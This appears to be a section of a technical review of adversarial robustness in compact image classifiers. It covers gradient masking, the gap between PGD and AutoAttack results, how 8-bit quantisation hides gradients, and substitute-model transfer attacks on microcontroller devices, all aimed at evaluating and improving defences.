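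TAM-NAS's tendency to select non-local layers in early blocks has no such support, because none of the controlled studies tested those layers. Most searches can't answer the other questions in the table either, because they usually optimize the connections and operations within a block and leave depth, width and activation functions to the designer (Huang et al., 2022).

Valentim and colleagues object that both Huang studies cover only adversarially trained networks, most of them residual. For a compact network that will have adversarial training anyway, the focus on residual networks matters more, since the blocks of ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 are very different from those of a WRN-34. Narrowing the last stage of either compact network would save different amounts of storage and arithmetic, and it might remove capacity that the network needs.

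## Testing the results with stronger attacks and on real devices

Robust accuracy is usually measured on CIFAR-10 images, with the network running in 32-bit arithmetic on a graphics card and an attacker who knows every weight and changes the pixels directly. A network on a phone or microcontroller often runs in 8-bit arithmetic and gets its images from a camera, and the attacker may know less about it, so the published figure can be too low for an attacker with limited access. It can also be too high if the attack used in the test was weak.

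A stronger attack typically lowers the robust accuracy of adversarially trained compact networks by three to five percentage points. Choosing a better training method can raise robust accuracy by more than that. Rounding to 8 bits makes undefended networks look much more robust than they are.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient gives an attack poor directions for finding them. PGD then fails, and the network looks robust. This can happen when an overconfident network's gradients round to zero. It can also happen when the gradient is accurate at the starting point but still leads the attack in the wrong direction.

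Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by up to 8 steps in either direction. As the value increases, the loss falls slightly until +1, then rises to 3.0 at +8. As the value decreases, the loss rises slowly to 0.4 at −8. The gradient at the original value points towards −8, so PGD starting there ends at −8 and does little harm. A random start lands beyond +1 with probability 7/16, and PGD then reaches +8. With five random starts, at least one would reach +8 94% of the time. Restarts are much less reliable for a real picture with 3,072 values, where the harmful region may be a tiny part of the allowed range.

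Gradient masking can be unintentional. Sun and colleagues trained undefended networks on more and more data, including generated pictures. With enough data, the networks resisted nearly all attacks, while their gradients almost vanished. Sun and colleagues concluded that the robustness was real because the networks had no defensive mechanism that could hide gradients, but high confidence alone is enough to hide them. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which does not use the training loss, also rose, but only at larger amounts of data. This is better evidence of robustness, though far from conclusive.

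A few patterns in published results suggest masking:

- PGD does hardly more damage than FGSM, as with the most robust MORAS network.
- A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy. In the RC-NAS tests, quadrupling it cost less than one point.
- An attack that uses no gradients beats one that does.
- Adversarial examples made on a different network do more damage than a direct attack.

### From PGD to AutoAttack

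AutoAttack catches many cases of gradient masking, partly because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Li and colleagues tested two student architectures on CIFAR-10 with both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table shows seven of their nine training methods. Squeeze training adds low-loss examples to adversarial training, and PeerAiD distills from a specialized peer network.

| Training method | MobileNetV2, PGD | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack |
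|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 49.2% | 45.1% | 51.5% | 48.0% |
| TRADES | 50.0% | 46.5% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| Squeeze training | 52.0% | 47.1% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| ARD | 52.5% | 48.7% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| PeerAiD | 53.7% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 50.3% |
| AdaAD | 54.1% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 52.0% |
| CGARD | 55.0% | 50.9% | 56.5% | 52.5% |

Across all nine methods, MobileNetV2's robust accuracy was 3.5 to 4.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and ResNet-18's was 3.2 to 4.2 points lower. On CIFAR-100, the drop for MobileNetV2 was 4.5 to 5.5 points from a much lower starting level. With TRADES, for example, its robust accuracy fell from 28.2% to 23.2%, so almost a fifth of the robustness measured with PGD disappeared under AutoAttack.

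Accuracy drops by a similar amount across methods when AutoAttack replaces PGD, so PGD accuracy is enough to rank the methods roughly. It is less reliable for small differences. PeerAiD beat ARD by 1.2 points on MobileNetV2 under PGD but by only 0.1 under AutoAttack, and squeeze training's lead over TRADES shrank from 2.0 points to 0.6. An architecture search that raises PGD accuracy by one point may therefore not have made the network more robust.

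The papers on the ARNAS, RC-NAS, NERO-Net and ZCPRob searches report AutoAttack results. The figures for E2RNAS, MORAS, ProARD and TAM-NAS come from PGD or weaker attacks, as do the main comparisons for MORAS-SH and TRNAS. The survey by Gambella and colleagues lists nine searches for adversarial robustness but gives no AutoAttack accuracies for them, though the original papers may include some.

ARNAS lost about as much accuracy as the networks in the table, falling from 55.9% under PGD to 52.7% under the stronger attack. If the best TAM-NAS network also lost three to five points, its 34.4% under 50-step PGD would become roughly 30%. This is only a guess, because nobody has tested that network with the stronger attack and masking can make the drop far larger.

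### Separating the architecture from the training

The same results show how easily a gain from training can be mistaken for a gain from architecture. ResNet-18 has about five times as many weights as MobileNetV2, but beat it by only 1.1 to 2.9 points under AutoAttack when both were trained with the same method. Changing the training method moved MobileNetV2's score by 5.8 points, and a MobileNetV2 trained with CGARD is 2.8 points more robust than a ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD.

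A searched network with a recent training method could easily beat an older baseline even if the search contributed nothing. The reverse can happen too, as the low robust accuracy of TAM-NAS suggests.

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, tried to isolate the effect of architecture by using no adversarial training. They compared hand-designed networks with ones found by architecture search on four datasets. The table shows some of their results against 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Flowers-102 is a set of about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

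| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | Flowers-102, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% | 11.2% |
| VGG-16 | 94.1% | 52.4% | 20.0% | 27.6% |
| DARTS | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% | 19.3% |
| P-DARTS | 97.1% | 58.7% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| NSGA-Net | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% | 2.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the searched networks did better than the hand-designed ones under FGSM but worse under PGD. Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that searched networks resist weak attacks on simple tasks, while hand-designed networks are more robust to strong attacks and on harder tasks.

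They also tested whether the search or the search space caused the low robustness. Random architectures from the DARTS search space averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD over four runs, twice as much as the architecture DARTS found. They had somewhat fewer parameters and 1.5 points less clean accuracy. Their accuracy under PGD varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. An ensemble of several small random networks, with the usual total number of cells, reached 21.7% and varied much less. This suggests that searching for clean accuracy alone can lead to fragile networks.

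However, the attacks were probably too weak to support firm conclusions. An undefended ResNet-18 should not keep 24% of its accuracy at this budget, and Li and colleagues measured 0.01% for theirs. On ImageNet, AutoPGD should be the stronger attack, but it left the ResNet-18 with 21.7% accuracy (counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the top five), while ordinary PGD left 2.4%. Gradient masking caused by overconfident outputs could explain the CIFAR-10 figures. If so, the hand-designed networks may have looked better only because their gradients were harder to follow.

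The networks also differ in size, and nobody would deploy an undefended network for its robustness. It would be more useful to compare a searched network with a hand-designed one that has the same number of parameters, training both adversarially with the same settings and attacking both with AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues (2021) come closest by comparing two versions of a DARTS network, but their comparison measures the effect of changing one architecture, not the benefit of searching.

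### How 8-bit rounding hides gradients

Quantisation stores weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) as integers with few bits. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, finds that 8-bit integers remain the practical default for small devices. The usual scheme replaces a number x by the integer

q = round(x / s) + z

where s is the step size and z is the integer that represents zero. The device computes with q, which stands for the value s(q − z).

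Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase, with zero slope on each step and an undefined slope at the edges. An attack that estimates the slope by trying nearby inputs also has trouble. Suppose activations are rounded to the nearest multiple of s = 0.02, and the attack moves an activation up and down by 0.001. Without rounding, the slope would be 1. At 1.0030, both trial values round to 1.00, so the estimated slope is 0. At 1.0095, the trial values 1.0085 and 1.0105 round to 1.00 and 1.02, so the estimate is 0.02/0.002 = 10.

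Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, measured this in networks for microcontrollers. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small eight-layer ResNet in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounded it to 16 or 8 bits. When they estimated its gradients by small trial changes, 70% of the values were zero in the 32-bit version, 73% in the 16-bit and 88% in the 8-bit.

They then tested each version with several attacks. ZOO estimates gradients from the network's class probabilities. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, also uses these probabilities. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class. It starts from a picture that the network already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original.

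| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, max norm | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

Rounding to 8 bits lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, but it is a weaker defence than the first two attacks suggest. ZOO failed to change the pictures at all. When Costa and Pinto ran Square Attack on the 32-bit version and gave the resulting pictures to the 8-bit one, accuracy fell to 29.9%, compared with 82.3% when they attacked the 8-bit version directly. The direct attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that existed.

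Costa and Pinto nevertheless argue that rounding moves pictures further from the decision boundary, because the Boundary Attack needed an average Euclidean change of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit network and only 0.19 to fool the 32-bit one. Their own transfer result weakens this argument, since most of the Square Attack examples fooled the 8-bit network even though their average change was 0.65, about half of 1.38. The staircase probably also hindered the Boundary Attack, so that it found larger changes than necessary.

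Rounding gives some protection against the smallest perturbations. DeepFool, an attack that tries to push a picture only just past the decision boundary, cut the 32-bit network's accuracy to 6.6%, but the 8-bit network still got 78.4% of the same pictures right. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a third of one step in an 8-bit picture, so rounding the picture itself removes much of the attack. An attacker can get around this by making the change slightly larger.

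Each bit removed doubles the step size, so steps at 4 bits would be 16 times as wide as at 8. Wider steps should increase both the masking and the protection against tiny changes, but would probably also reduce clean accuracy more. Costa and Pinto tested only 8 and 16 bits, the options their microcontroller software allows.

The benefit of adversarial training appears to survive quantisation. Costa and Pinto tried six defences, and those that change training, including PGD training, generally increased the distance to the decision boundary, both before and after quantisation. These defences add no work on the device. Filters that clean up each image before classification worked better against small perturbations but failed against larger ones, and a microcontroller may not have the computing power to run them. It therefore makes sense to train a compact network adversarially, quantise it,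 and then test the quantised version, including with adversarial examples generated from the 32-bit version.

### Copying a network and attacking the copy

An attacker needs the 32-bit network to transfer examples from it, and may not have it. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, built a substitute by questioning the device. They assumed that the attacker has the device for a while, can feed pictures into the connection from its camera, and can see only the final answer, for example from an output pin that switches on when the device detects a person. The attack has three steps:

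1. Send 50,000 pictures to the device and record its answers.
2. Train a copy on these pictures and answers for ten epochs, starting from a public network already trained on ImageNet.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on the copy at ε = 8/255, and send the results to the device.

On CIFAR-10, the copies agreed with the 8-bit network on about 83% of pictures. PGD examples made on a copy cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. They lowered a 32-bit version's accuracy nearly as much, from 84.8% to 40.2%.

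Huckelberry and colleagues' figures support the reading that both versions are about equally vulnerable, and that rounding merely stops some direct attacks from showing it. This is simpler than their own conclusion that their method exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their comparison with those direct attacks is also uneven. They report an advantage of more than 20 points over the best attack that uses class probabilities, but the max-norm Square Attack in that comparison changed pixels by only about 0.01, a third of the change they allowed their own method. The other version of Square Attack, which did better, limits the total squared change instead.

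Copying worked less well for a network that detects people in 96×96 pictures. The copies reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 86% for the original, and the transferred attack lowered the device's accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%. Here FGSM lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD, perhaps because PGD fitted its changes too closely to the details of a poor copy.

Huckelberry and colleagues queried the network with its own training pictures, which a real attacker could plausibly do only if the manufacturer trained on a public dataset. An attacker who controls the camera connection also doesn't need the change to be invisible, since no person sees the picture. The more worrying possibility is that the attacker copies one device and then prints a sticker or a piece of clothing that fools every other device of the same model. Huckelberry and colleagues raise this danger, but their experiments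 use only digital pictures.

Adversarial training helps considerably against transferred examples. When Li and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with PGD examples generated on three other robust networks, it kept between 63% and 65% accuracy, compared with 51.5% under a direct attack. CGARD, a better training method, led PGD training by 4.9 points under direct PGD but by only 1.7 to 2.9 points on transferred examples.

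Limiting an attacker's access therefore helps, but a designer should not count on it for a phone. An app that classifies pictures without a server has to store its network on the phone, where anyone who installs the app can try to extract it. Encryption makes this harder, but the phone must decrypt the weights to use them. An attacker who extracts the network has the full access that PGD and AutoAttack assume. A designer is therefore safer planning around the network's accuracy under a strong attack with full access.

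An attacker with full access to a rounded network still cannot use its gradients directly. A common workaround is to compute the rounded outputs as usual but treat the slope of each rounding step as 1. Costa and Pinto say this does not work for networks in their microcontroller format, so they would convert the weights back to 32 bits, attack that version and transfer the resulting adversarial inputs to the rounded network.

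### Parameters, operations and latency

Whether a robust network is practical also depends on how fast it runs. The query times of Huckelberry and colleagues give a rough idea for three microcontroller boards. Dividing the total time by the 50,000 pictures gives the time per picture:

| Board | CIFAR-10 network | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 0.24 s | 0.16 s |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 0.13 s | 0.09 s |
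| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |

The CIFAR-10 network takes about seven times as long on the slowest board as on the fastest, and the person detector takes a little over four times as long. On the fastest board, both networks take the same time because the camera delivers only 30 pictures per second, so making either network smaller would save no time there. A search that minimizes parameters or MACs might therefore give up robustness without making the device any faster. Requiring the network to take less than 1/30 of a second per picture instead would avoid this problem.

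Working memory is another limit that parameter counts don't measure. The best-supported rule for robust compact networks is to move channels from late layers to early ones, but early channels use more memory. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet, an early channel covers a 32×32 grid and a late one an 8×8 grid, so at 8 bits per value each early channel takes up 1,024 bytes, 16 times as much as a late one.

Searches that measure latency have existed for years, but most don't account for attacks. FBNet, for example, optimized accuracy and latency, which it estimated from a table of layer times. According to Gambella and colleagues, its network needs 295 million FLOPs, takes 23.1 milliseconds on a Samsung S8 phone and reaches 74.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Of the nine adversarial searches in their survey, six leave computing requirements out of their objectives, NADAR limits FLOPs and ANAS reduces MACs. Only RoHNAS,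 which uses NSGA-II, includes latency, energy and memory. Its search took about 2,000 GPU hours and targeted a specialized chip, not a phone. The survey lists its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 86.1%, so high that the attack was probably much weaker than the usual 8/255.

HERCULES, the framework that Gambella and colleagues propose, would combine these aims. It treats accuracy, robustness and hardware costs as separate objectives and also sets a limit for each:

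accuracy > A, robustness > R, and cost i < Cᵢ for every hardware cost i

Gambella and colleagues set out twelve requirements for an architecture search, including realistic hardware costs and robustness estimates that take little computation. These costs should be measured on the target device where possible. The framework also covers networks that adapt while running, for instance by stopping early on easy pictures, and networks that keep learning new tasks.

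HERCULES is a plan and reports no experiments. It also suggests a benchmark, and its example tests blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, hardware noise and learning over time. The example includes no adversarial attack, so a network could do well on it and still fail completely under PGD. It also measures efficiency in MACs and energy, although the plan's first requirement is to move beyond MACs.

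### Beyond CIFAR-10

Images on a phone are usually larger than CIFAR-10's 32×32 pixels, and a network there may have to distinguish far more than ten classes. Sun and colleagues varied image size and the number of classes in undefended networks. Robustness generally fell as the images got larger, although at very small sizes it first rose under most attacks. It also fell as the number of classes grew. Results on CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate what a compact network can achieve. For instance, the CGARD-trained MobileNetV2 is only about half as accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

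It is less clear whether the best architecture stays the same across datasets. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that VGG-16 was less robust than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but more than twice as robust on the flower pictures. Ou and colleagues, however, say that ARNAS disproves the idea that searched architectures transfer badly to complex tasks when robustness matters. The networks in NAS-RobBench-201 kept a similar order on three datasets after adversarial training, which also suggests that rankings are stable. That evidence is more relevant to a defended network, but it comes only from small pictures and one narrow search space.

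Tests on realistic tasks for small devices are even rarer, and an attack that works on one task can fail on another. The Boundary Attack, which had removed nearly all the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 network, did not lower the accuracy of their person detector at all, in either 32-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The detector was still vulnerable to JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount. JSMA reduced the accuracy of the 32-bit version to 0%, and the same altered pictures left the 8-bit version at 49.4%, about what guessing would give.
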